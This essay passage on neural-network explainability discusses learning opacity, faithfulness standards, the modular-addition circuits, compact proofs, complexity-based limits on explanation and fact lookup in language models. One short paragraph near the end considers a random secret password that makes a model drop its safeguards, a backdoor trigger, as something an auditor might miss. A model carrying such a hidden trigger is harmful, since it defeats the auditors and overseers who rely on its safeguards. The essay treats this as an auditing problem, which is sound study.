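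He thinks training-opacity is harder to reduce. For m batches of data and n parameters, he counts at least m × n² interactions to summarise, or 10¹⁸ with a million of each. Predicting the final parameters from a few dozen characteristics of the data would reduce this to tens of millions of numbers, but would skip all the steps in between. Even so, he holds that the training history is inaccessible only if nobody kept it. He contrasts this with a doctor who associates sleep apnoea with bushy eyebrows because all her apnoea patients happened to have them. Nobody recorded how she formed that association, whereas developers can store the starting weights and the order of the data.

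### Does complexity make training permanently opaque?

A complete record of training may not be enough to understand it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that designers have full access to the training process and still don't understand how the weights evolve, or related phenomena such as why one training run succeeds and another stalls. They call this "learning opacity", which is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity. They trace it to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to initial conditions, feedback and sensitivity to context.

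An invented miniature of the tank network has simple versions of all three. Each photograph supplies two numbers. Brightness b is 2 in sunshine and −2 under cloud, and shape s is 1 for a friendly tank and −1 for an enemy tank. The network computes

score = v·b + w·s

and calls the tank friendly if the score is positive. The target is 1 for friendly tanks and −1 for enemy tanks. After each photograph, training changes each weight by

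ε × (target − score) × input

where ε is a small constant. In the training photographs b is always twice s, so v always changes by twice as much as w. If both weights start at 0, they approach v = 0.4 and w = 0.2, which gives every training photograph the right score. But a friendly tank under cloud then scores −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the network calls it an enemy.

The starting weights affect what the network learns. If w starts at 0.5 instead, training leads to v = 0.2 and w = 0.6. The network classifies the training photographs just as well, but it now correctly gives a friendly tank under cloud a score of 0.2. In some natural systems, even tiny differences grow quickly. Stein and Raidl cite a model of animal populations, x → 4x(1 − x), in which starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 lead after ten steps to about 0.53 and 0.996.

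Their evidence for real networks concerns the probability distribution from which developers draw the starting weights. Kaiming He and colleagues found a network that learned with one distribution but failed with another. Glorot and Bengio found differences in test error of up to 12%. Developers can rarely predict such effects before training, so they often have to guess. But changing the distribution alters all the starting weights together, so this is weaker evidence of sensitivity than the effect of tiny differences in the population model.

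Feedback arises because each weight's change depends on all the current weights and then affects the next change to all of them. In the miniature, v soon removes most of the error, so little error remains to push w up. If shape were the only input, w would approach 1, but it stops at 0.2. Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be one reason why researchers lack a workable theory of how weights evolve in realistic networks. Without such a theory, researchers have to rely on experiments, which are often biased towards the desired result or use poorly defined concepts, and other teams cannot always reproduce the findings.

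For a network, the context is the training data and their order. If the photographer adds some friendly tanks under cloud and enemy tanks in sunshine, the miniature approaches v = 0 and w = 1 from any starting point. Real networks can react to much smaller changes. Stein and Raidl cite work by Koh and Liang in which an invisible change to one training image reversed the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl say it is an open question whether this sensitivity also rules out general explanations of training, because they know of no study that has tested this.

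They conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", since removing any of the three properties would change how networks learn. But opacity can be overcome even when its source can't be removed. The miniature has all three properties in a mild form, yet the engineers can explain why it relies on the weather. Brightness and shape always went together in the training photographs, brightness had the larger numbers, and both weights started at 0. This explanation holds for any order of the photographs, so the engineers don't need the full history. Large networks are non-linear and may amplify differences that the miniature only preserves, so they may not have an equally simple explanation.

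The comparison with nature also supports permanent opacity less than it seems to. Scientists cannot measure the starting state of a natural system exactly, and small errors can ruin a prediction. Stein and Raidl accept that machine learning doesn't have this problem, because researchers know every starting weight and can repeat the training with one thing changed. Researchers still can't foresee the outcome without doing the calculation. Stein and Raidl deny that learning opacity is due to cognitive limitation, but this part of it does depend on what human experts can foresee, and a better theory might help them foresee more.

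They themselves see promise in coarse-graining, which describes training by a few summary quantities instead of every weight. For the miniature with its original photographs, one such quantity is v − 2w, which training never changes. If it starts below −0.75, the trained network will classify a friendly tank under cloud correctly, but if it starts above that, the network will classify by the weather.

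## When a system counts as explained

The engineers of the miniature tank network can use the quantity v − 2w to predict how it will classify a friendly tank under cloud, but not what either weight will be after the fiftieth photograph. This is enough if their task was to explain why the network classifies tanks by the weather, but most of the work remains if they also have to account for every change in the weights.

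Residual opacity therefore depends on the standard an explanation must meet, which is the E in the notation R(A, T, E, S). People may want an explanation to match the system's outputs, match the causal steps inside it, cover every input, be short enough to grasp, or answer the question they asked. An explanation that meets one of these standards may not meet the others.

### Right outputs from the wrong steps

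Matching the outputs is the easiest standard to check. For the loan network with nine numbers, the rule "0.794 if exactly one of the two conditions holds, otherwise 0.206" gives the right risk for all four applicants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this kind of match behavioural faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which is how closely the intermediate activations an explanation implies at each layer match the model's own over some range of data.

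Suppose someone says that one hidden unit in the loan network detects high earners outside the centre, the other detects low earners in the centre, and the risk is high if either unit is active. This explanation gives the right output in all four cases but describes the steps incorrectly. h₁ counts how many of the two conditions hold (high income and being in the centre), and h₂ is active only when both hold. For a high earner in the centre, the real activations are 2 and 1, whereas the explanation implies 0 and 0.

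Altering the network reveals the mistake. If the explanation were true, deleting either unit would lower the risk for one of the two risky groups and leave the other unchanged. Instead, deleting h₂ raises the risk for high earners in the centre from 0.206 to 0.983 and changes nobody else's, while deleting h₁ lowers the risk for both risky groups to 0.206. This kind of deletion, called ablation, can expose a false account of the network's steps even when the account predicts every output.

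Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that explanations have a definite target, the "ur-explanation", which is an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue that each model has only one, although researchers have sometimes found several circuits that seem to account for the same behaviour. Their definition also needs a criterion besides faithfulness, because a complete copy of the weights is as faithful as an explanation can be but explains nothing.

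### Coverage, brevity and the question asked

Both kinds of faithfulness are defined for a particular range of inputs, so an auditor who wants a guarantee about all loan applicants can't rely on a surrogate built only on those in the centre. When there are too many possible inputs to check, researchers usually test a sample and hope the results hold for the rest.

An explanation can also miss parts of the model. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) require a complete explanation to cover every part and every way the parts combine. Someone may know that one part of a medical model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure, but not whether the model adds or multiplies the two. Merry and colleagues call a model explainable if a complete explanation exists, and explained to the extent that somebody has supplied one. They offer this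 criterion only as a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it might still be explainable in some other way.

Requiring brevity rules out the copy of the weights, but brevity can be measured in several ways. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to write it down, and its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. These measures may rank two explanations differently. A short description is also not always one that people can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark in their earlier paper that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

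Zednik's stakeholders also differ in what they can use. Merry and colleagues define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. The rejected loan applicant may want to know what she could change to get a different result. A correct account of h₁ and h₂ would not help her much, but an engineer needs one before deleting a unit.

### How much an explanation may leave out

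Few explanations match a network exactly, so someone has to decide how close a match is required. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote what they call Dmitry's Koan, a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that one also has to choose how to measure precision. The rule "high if exactly one condition holds" describes the loan network perfectly if the bank only cares whether a risk is above or below 0.5, but it is too imprecise if the bank uses the third decimal place to set interest rates.

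Some critics of XAI think that surrogates such as LIME fail as explanations however precise they are. A surrogate computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives a different prediction, so these critics regard it as a rationalisation that gives people a false sense of understanding. The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in 2022 that both complaints also apply to good scientific models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they didn't interact. They do interact, and a more accurate equation exists, but students who learn the simple law still understand something about gases.

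Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies can help in the same ways. A linear formula is simple enough to follow. Setting a feature's influence to zero shows that the feature makes no important difference, as when LIME greyed out the animals and revealed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow. And because LIME covers only small changes to the input, an applicant learns about changes she might realistically make. Fleisher also points out that a perfectly faithful simple surrogate would make the original network unnecessary. It may be impossible for an explanation to be both simple and completely faithful, and there is a theorem to that effect for explanations much simpler than the model.

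This seems to answer the claim that unfaithful explanations can't provide any understanding. But physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down, while users of a surrogate often don't know when it does. A high earner in the centre who learns that her income lowers her risk has learned something true, but it stops being true if she moves out of the centre. Fleisher concedes that XAI methods often disagree about which features mattered and that attackers can fool some of them. He thinks users should judge surrogates as scientists judge other models, by how well they predict. That test is reasonable for ordinary cases but much weaker when people need a guarantee about rare ones.

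### A network that adds by turning dials

One of the most thorough explanations of a trained network concerns a very easy task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and the network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It has an attention layer, which combines information about the two numbers, and an ordinary hidden layer of 512 neurons, called the MLP layer. The network scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

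Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets how far the point moves around the circle when a increases by 1. With k = 14, the number 100 sits at about 140.2 degrees and 50 at about 70.1 degrees.

The network then adds the two angles, using the standard identities

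cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 100 and 50, the first line is (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940), or about −0.864. That is the cosine of 210.3 degrees, the angle of 37 on the same dial. Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because every 113 steps lead back to the same point on the dial.

Finally, the network compares this position with that of every candidate answer c:

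cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The result is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise. On a single dial the difference can be tiny. With k = 14, the wrong answer 45 gets 0.998, because eight steps on that dial bring the hand almost back to where it started. The network therefore uses five dials and adds up the results. With equal weights (the real network's are somewhat unequal), three of the candidates for 100 + 50 score as follows:

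| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs and candidates. But this fit might be a coincidence, or describe only the outputs, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) much worse. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. They also identified ten directions in the MLP layer's activity, a sine and a cosine for each dial, that the network uses to produce its answer. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, the network did worse than if it had given every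 answer the same score.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. Replacing these 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

Oddly, some of these replacements improved the network. An explanation that outperforms the system does not describe it exactly, because it omits whatever made the system perform worse. Fleisher would presumably call this a successful idealisation, and for most purposes it is one. But it leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained, which matters to anyone who wants to know exactly what the network computes.

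The explanation also helped clarify how these networks learn. They learn their training pairs quickly but fail on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when they rather suddenly succeed. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the dials developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. The jump came afterwards, while a penalty on large weights was removing the memorised answers. They still could not predict when a jump would happen.

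### What "fully reverse-engineered" left out

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm for modular addition, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes it that way. But later work found gaps in the account, the first of which concerned networks that looked almost the same.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention layer to always give the two numbers equal weight. These networks also placed numbers on circles but used a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues call the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

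The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the point halfway between 1 and 5. The point halfway between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on a twelve-hour clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9. The network can find the answer by identifying the line the midpoint is on. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

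The two algorithms predict different scores for a candidate c on one dial:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. One circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of pairs, but three together reached 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

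Checking only the final answers would not have distinguished the Clock from the Pizza, nor would finding circles inside the network, since both algorithms use them. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others that used no circles. Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one algorithm to another, so an explanation of one trained network may be false of another, even if both do the same task equally well.

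Another gap was in the MLP layer. The trigonometric identities require multiplying one activation by another, which a single neuron cannot do. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs. The paper works this out for Pizza networks that add modulo 59.

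Their key observation concerned two angles for each neuron. One is the angle on the dial to which the neuron responds most strongly, and the other describes which answers it then favours. The second was almost exactly twice the first, and across the layer the angles were spread fairly evenly around the circle. This pattern matches a known integral:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

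where φ runs once around the circle, from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. Each neuron in effect supplies one thin rectangle under the curve on the left, and the layer adds the rectangles up, much as a student approximates an area on squared paper. No neuron multiplies anything. Yip and colleagues report that the pattern also held in 150 other networks, though all of this concerns the Pizza. It doesn't automatically tell us what the MLP layer does in the network that adds modulo 113.

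Researchers are still revising their account of these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks are two versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several different divisions. If so, whether the two kinds of network work in the same way depends on how much detail the description includes, as Dmitry's Koan would suggest. The circles also appear in a quite different kind of system. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds periodic features and the same identities in an image generator that does arithmetic with pictures of numbers.

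Multiplication modulo a prime is an instructive recent case. Researchers looked for dials inside networks that had learned it, but found a mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a much less intelligible method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, they had described the activity in the wrong terms. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add the exponents and get 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7, the same as 8. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few frequencies are enough to describe the network, which is again adding on dials. The apparent complexity came from the description. Someone without the concept of a discrete logarithm (the exponent used here) would still have found the network opaque.

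### Turning an explanation into a proof

All this evidence depends on people judging whether a fit is good enough. Gross and colleagues developed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, then judge the explanation by how little computation it takes to check the proof and how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

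Running the network on every input is always a valid proof, and it requires no understanding. For addition modulo 113, this takes 12,769 runs and gives the exact accuracy. Yip and colleagues regard it as the null interpretation, the baseline that other interpretations should improve on. A proof can be shorter only if it uses some fact about the network that covers many inputs at once, for example that the neurons approximate an integral. If the supposed fact is badly wrong, the short proof will guarantee very little. The test therefore combines several standards: the proof has to cover every input, its length measures brevity, and the tightness of its bound measures faithfulness. It doesn't test whether anyone finds the explanation illuminating, and Gross and colleagues say that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

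"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tried this approach on transformers even simpler than the addition network, with one attention layer and no MLP layer, that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. Understanding more of the mechanism allowed more efficient proofs, but the researchers could not significantly shorten the part about what the attention layer passes on from each number. The paper names "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle.

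An invented example shows why such errors are so damaging. Suppose an explanation correctly implies that the right answer beats its nearest rival by 5 points, but leaves out 100 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1 points in no discernible pattern. If their signs are independent, they mostly cancel out and change the lead by about 1 point, so the network nearly always answers correctly. But a proof that uses only their size has to allow for the case where all 100 reduce the lead, by a total of 10 points. The proof therefore can't guarantee the right answer, even though the explanation is nearly right. Calculating every small effect for every input would restore the guarantee, but it would make the proof long again. In a network with several layers, the allowance for error in one layer carries into the next and grows.

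Yip and colleagues could bound the error of the integral for their MLP layer without running every pair of numbers, because the neurons' angles are so regular. Even there, they aimed only for a non-vacuous bound, meaning that the possible error is smaller than the quantity the layer computes.

The structureless remainder of a network may yet be explained. "Structureless" means that researchers have found no pattern in it, and the frequencies in the multiplication network looked patternless until someone tried discrete logarithms. But some of the remainder may be an accident of the starting weights and the training data, with no description shorter than a list of the numbers. The proofs don't distinguish these possibilities. They do show that, even in a toy network, a remainder that hardly matters on average can defeat a guarantee about every input. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for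 guarantees about typical errors rather than worst-case ones. This would allow much shorter proofs, but only by lowering the standard E, and an auditor worried about one rare and disastrous input might have good reason to refuse.

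## The argument from incompressibility

Some of what a network computes may have no pattern for anyone to find. One argument for permanent opacity starts from this possibility:

- A model that performs well in a complex world must contain a great deal of information that nobody can shorten.
- A complete explanation of the model must carry all of that information.
- People can grasp only short explanations.
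- So nobody can grasp a complete explanation of such a model.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, a May 2026 preprint by Suzuki and Wang, proves a mathematical version of the argument. The proof requires a measure of information that doesn't depend on how wordy the explainer is.

### Patterned strings and random strings

The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Suzuki and Wang give the example of "01" written a million times, a string of two million characters that a one-line program can print. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no such program, because there are far more long strings than short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits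 shorter than the string itself.

Switching programming languages changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any object by no more than a constant, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length. A bigger problem is that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is low, but failing to find one proves very little. For example, the first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them.

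For a system that responds to inputs, the relevant quantity is the conditional complexity C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces the output y when given the input x. If y is a copy of x, C(y | x) is small however long x is.

### Perplexity plus explanation

Suzuki and Wang consider a system that, for an input x, gives every possible output y a probability Q(y | x). They count a text as a completely faithful explanation if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate these probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. They measure performance by log perplexity, −log Q(y | x), which is small when the system gives a high probability to the output it ought to produce. Their theorem is

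−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where |e| is the number of characters in an explanation of how the system responds to x, and L is the largest number of bits that any character takes up. The constant c is the same for every system, input and output. In words, the log perplexity plus the length of the explanation, with a small logarithmic extra, is at least the complexity of the output, up to a constant.

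The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. All the possible outputs can be laid side by side on a line from 0 to 1, each on a segment as long as its probability. Anyone with the explanation can draw this line, and then needs only enough binary digits to locate a point inside an output's segment to pick out that output. That takes about ten digits for an output with probability 1/1,024, and about −log Q(y | x) digits in general. The explanation and these digits, together with a fixed decoder, make up a program that prints y, and no such program can be shorter than C(y | x). The logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation stops and the digits begin.

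Suppose an output has a complexity of 10,000 bits given the input, and the model's log perplexity is 2,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation and the logarithmic term must supply the other 8,000 bits. The logarithmic term is about 26 bits, so the explanation needs about 7,970 bits, or about 1,140 characters at 7 bits each.

At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang cite, this takes about a minute. The theorem can never require an explanation much longer than the output, because one program for any output is a copy of it with an instruction to print. If a chatbot's answer fills a page, the theorem requires at most about a page of explanation. The real explanation might have to be longer, since it must also give the probabilities of all the other answers the chatbot could have given, but the theorem doesn't show that.

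### When the explanation has to be long

Even a very complex output may need almost no explanation. Suppose the right response to a prompt is 10,000 fresh coin tosses. The output has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, but even the best possible model has a log perplexity of 10,000 bits, because nobody can predict coin tosses. The inequality therefore holds without any explanation, and "it tosses fair coins" is a complete explanation of what the system does.

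Now suppose the right response is a particular random string of 10,000 bits, always the same. A good model gives that string a probability close to 1, so its log perplexity is close to 0, and the explanation must contain nearly all 10,000 bits. Suzuki and Wang use a similar case to show that their bound can exceed the bound that follows from the output's unpredictability alone, which they admit implies nothing about explanations. The theorem therefore gives a meaningful bound when the input determines the right output but no short program can compute it, as with memorised facts.

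They also point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input. The theorem gives a much larger minimum if we treat a long list of questions as one input and the list of answers as one output. Suppose a model stores a billion unrelated facts, and each answer could equally well have been any of about 1,000 things. Each answer then carries about 10 bits, so a complete explanation of the model has to carry about 10 billion. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person who reads English day and night takes in about 4 billion bits a year, so the explanation would take two and a half years to read.

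It is harder to say whether real models are like this. Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of calculating the complexity of a real environment. If somebody wrote a short program that produced good text, the complexity would be small and the problem would disappear. They think this won't happen, because nobody could generate text well enough before large language models, but they call it a hypothesis. The hypothesis seems safe for facts about people and places, but it is less obviously true of grammar or arithmetic, where a few rules cover many cases.

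The constant c is negative in the proof, and its magnitude grows with the length of the interpreter. An interpreter that could turn an English explanation into exact probabilities would have to understand English, so it might be as large as a language model. With an interpreter that size, the theorem would put no constraint on the explanation in the 10,000-bit example. Human readers also bring knowledge with them. "He played for the Chicago Bulls" is a short explanation of why someone is listed under basketball, but only for people who have heard of the team. A complete explanation therefore need not carry all of the model's information, since the reader may already have some of it.

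### Long explanations that people can use

A copy of a model's weights, together with the code that runs them, also counts as completely faithful by Suzuki and Wang's definition, but they deny that people can take it in. A model with a billion 16-bit weights, small by current standards, contains 16 billion bits and would take about four years to read without a break. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

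The argument from incompressibility assumes that a short description is necessary for understanding, not that it is sufficient. An impossibility proof needs only the necessary condition. The network that adds modulo 113 shows why a short description isn't enough. Its training data are sums, so anyone with the training script, the random seed and the same hardware and software can recreate every weight exactly. Because the script is short, the whole network has a low Kolmogorov complexity, including the parts in which researchers found no pattern. But a person could memorize the script without knowing that the network adds by using rotations around a circle. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their work, so a description can be short because it leaves all the computation to the reader.

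An explanation may not always need to be short either. Anyone who knows the alphabet can use a telephone directory without reading all of it, and can say why it gives a particular number for a particular name. The model with a billion facts might be explained in the same way, by a short account of how it recognises a question and finds the answer, plus an enormous table. A person with this explanation could answer any question about a single output. The questions left in R(A, T, E, S) would be those about all the outputs at once, such as whether anything in the table is dangerous, and a computer could answer some of those by searching the table.

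### Explanations that are almost right

An explanation that gets one probability slightly wrong is not completely faithful, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to future work, but Rao (2025) had already examined it in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and asks how small the error can be for explanations of at most k bits. Allowing more bits never increases this error, and it reaches zero when k equals the model's Kolmogorov complexity.

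Rao's complexity gap theorem states that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. If the two never differed, the explanation's short program would also compute the model, contradicting the assumption that the model has no program that short. But the theorem guarantees only one such input, so an explanation of a loan-approval model could be wrong about only one applicant in a billion.

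Rao makes a much stronger claim about a random function, which is in effect a table with a coin toss for every possible input. According to Rao, an explanation will almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs unless it is almost as long as the table. As printed, this is false, because an explanation could list 90% of the entries, give 0 for the rest, and be wrong about only around 5% of inputs. Rao's proof does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table.

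The true trade-off is a standard result of information theory. For a large random table, an explanation that is wrong about a fraction δ of the inputs (up to a half) needs about

1 + δ log₂ δ + (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

bits for each entry, which gives these lengths:

| Inputs the explanation gets wrong | Length needed, as a share of the table |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 10% | 53% |
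| 25% | 19% |

People gain little by accepting a few errors when the content is purely random. This makes the argument from incompressibility stronger than Suzuki and Wang's theorem does, but only for models, or parts of models, that consist of unrelated facts.

Suppose instead that a short rule gives the model's answer for 99% of those 1,048,576 inputs, and the other 1% are exceptions scattered at random. A complete explanation has to identify the exceptions, which takes about 85,000 bits, or 12,000 characters. Someone who can accept an error rate of 1% needs only the rule. A model can therefore have a short explanation that is almost always right, even if its complete explanation is long.

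Rao also considers functions whose output changes gradually with the input. One can explain such a function by dividing the space of inputs into a grid and listing one value for each cell. With ten divisions per input variable, this takes 100 values for two variables and 10 billion for ten. But a weighted average of ten variables also changes gradually and needs only ten numbers, so the grid gives a maximum for the length needed, not a minimum. Rao also states a minimum for all functions of this kind, but it fails for a function that has the same value everywhere. Explanations can be shorter if they only have to cover the data that actually occur. If those inputs have 1,000 variables but all lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the length of the explanation grows with the exponent 10 instead of 1,000.

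### Advice to regulators

Suzuki and Wang describe their result as a quadrilemma. A complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all be combined. Since people rarely want to give up any of the other three, they recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Where worse performance is acceptable, a simple surrogate with a complete explanation could replace the system. They think governance should assume that the faithfulness of AI explanations is "always incomplete".

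"Always" is too strong, since one sentence completely explains the nine-number loan network. For large language models the assumption is probably right, but a regulator learns very little from it. Under the theorem, an explanation is incomplete whether it is wrong in the tenth decimal place or misses the reason for half of the loan refusals.

Rao offers a trilemma in which no regulator can have all three of unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error. The proof depends on the error growing with the model's complexity. However, the bound Rao cites for this concerns the single worst input and doesn't depend on the model's complexity, so the average error could still be negligible. Rao also suggests that the EU's AI Act may contradict itself, because Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output while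 staying accurate. That would be a contradiction only if interpreting an output required an error-free explanation.

Rao is more convincing about how to write such rules. A demand for "full explainability" has no clear meaning until the regulator states how much error is acceptable and for which inputs. Rao suggests allowing less error where the risk is higher and setting different requirements for different purposes.

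### Which sport does Michael Jordan play?

Nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a model that reliably gives the right sport must have stored it. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how a language model does this. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

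A Google DeepMind team worked out the general route by which a model gets from an athlete's name to their sport. Early attention layers combine the parts of the name. The next few MLP layers recognise the combination and produce activity that represents the athlete, from which a simple probe can read the sport. The team narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers, but couldn't trace it to particular neurons or a single layer, or explain how the five layers carry it out. Their best guess was that there isn't much more to find, because these layers simply act as a lookup table with no internal structure to interpret.

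The facts in this case are short, even if they can't be compressed. If the three sports are equally common, each athlete's sport carries about 1.6 bits, so 1,500 athletes need about 2,400 bits, which would fit into 340 characters next to a list of the names. Anyone can read that table, so incompressible content doesn't seem to be what defeated the explanation. The researchers lacked an account of how the weights implement the table.

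The implementation may contain far more arbitrary detail than the facts do. Programmers often store data by hashing, which means scrambling each name into a meaningless code and filing the answer under that code. A commenter on the post noted that if the model does something similar, there are no interesting intermediate features to recover. Explaining the steps would then require reproducing the scrambling number by number, even though explaining the outputs requires only the table. Suzuki and Wang remark that their theorem also applies to a system's internal states, if one counts those states as part of the output.

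Nanda and colleagues took their failure as evidence against the goal of explaining everything in a model, but they didn't think it made interpretability useless. They recommended treating the lookup as a black box and studying how later layers use the facts, where they expected most of the interesting computation to happen. One of them later called the results "fairly negative" and had seen little work that built on them. Another post in Google DeepMind's series is about the kinds of explanation that are possible for pure memorisation.

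The commenter similarly hoped that no interesting reasoning depends much on memorisation that nobody can interpret. His example of pure memorisation was canary strings, which are random strings that people put into documents to check later whether a model trained on those documents. Some language models can recite them. A canary of 32 random hexadecimal digits carries 128 bits, and no rule produces it. For nearly every purpose, "the model has memorised this string" explains the recitation well enough.

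A secret password that made a model drop its safeguards could be equally random. An explanation that left out the password might be right about every other input and still be useless to an auditor. But the missing part would be only one line long, so the auditor could easily understand it if somebody found the password.

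## The argument from computational hardness

If a password consists of 32 random hexadecimal digits, a computer that tried a billion billion candidates a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. According to the argument from computational hardness, explaining a system can be infeasible in the same way. A system may have a short explanation that any engineer could follow and still stay opaque, because finding the explanation, or checking that it is correct, takes more computation than anyone will ever have.

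### Searching through subsets

Many explanations pick out the parts of a system that matter, such as the inputs that settled a loan decision or the neurons that carry out a task. With 30 components there are 2³⁰ possible selections, about a billion, and an ordinary computer can try them all. With 300 components there are about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each extra component doubles the number of selections, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more components in the same time.

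A problem can often be solved without checking every possible answer. There are far too many ways to order 300 names for a computer to try them all, but it can put the names in alphabetical order almost instantly. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. They use NP for the class of problems where a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it is slow to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most experts believe none exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP. The hardness results below depend on this assumption or on similar ones.

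### Which questions are hard for which models

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. One task is to find a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. In their example, a journal's software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and type smaller than 11 points. These two facts are a sufficient reason if the software would reject every paper that shares them, regardless of content.

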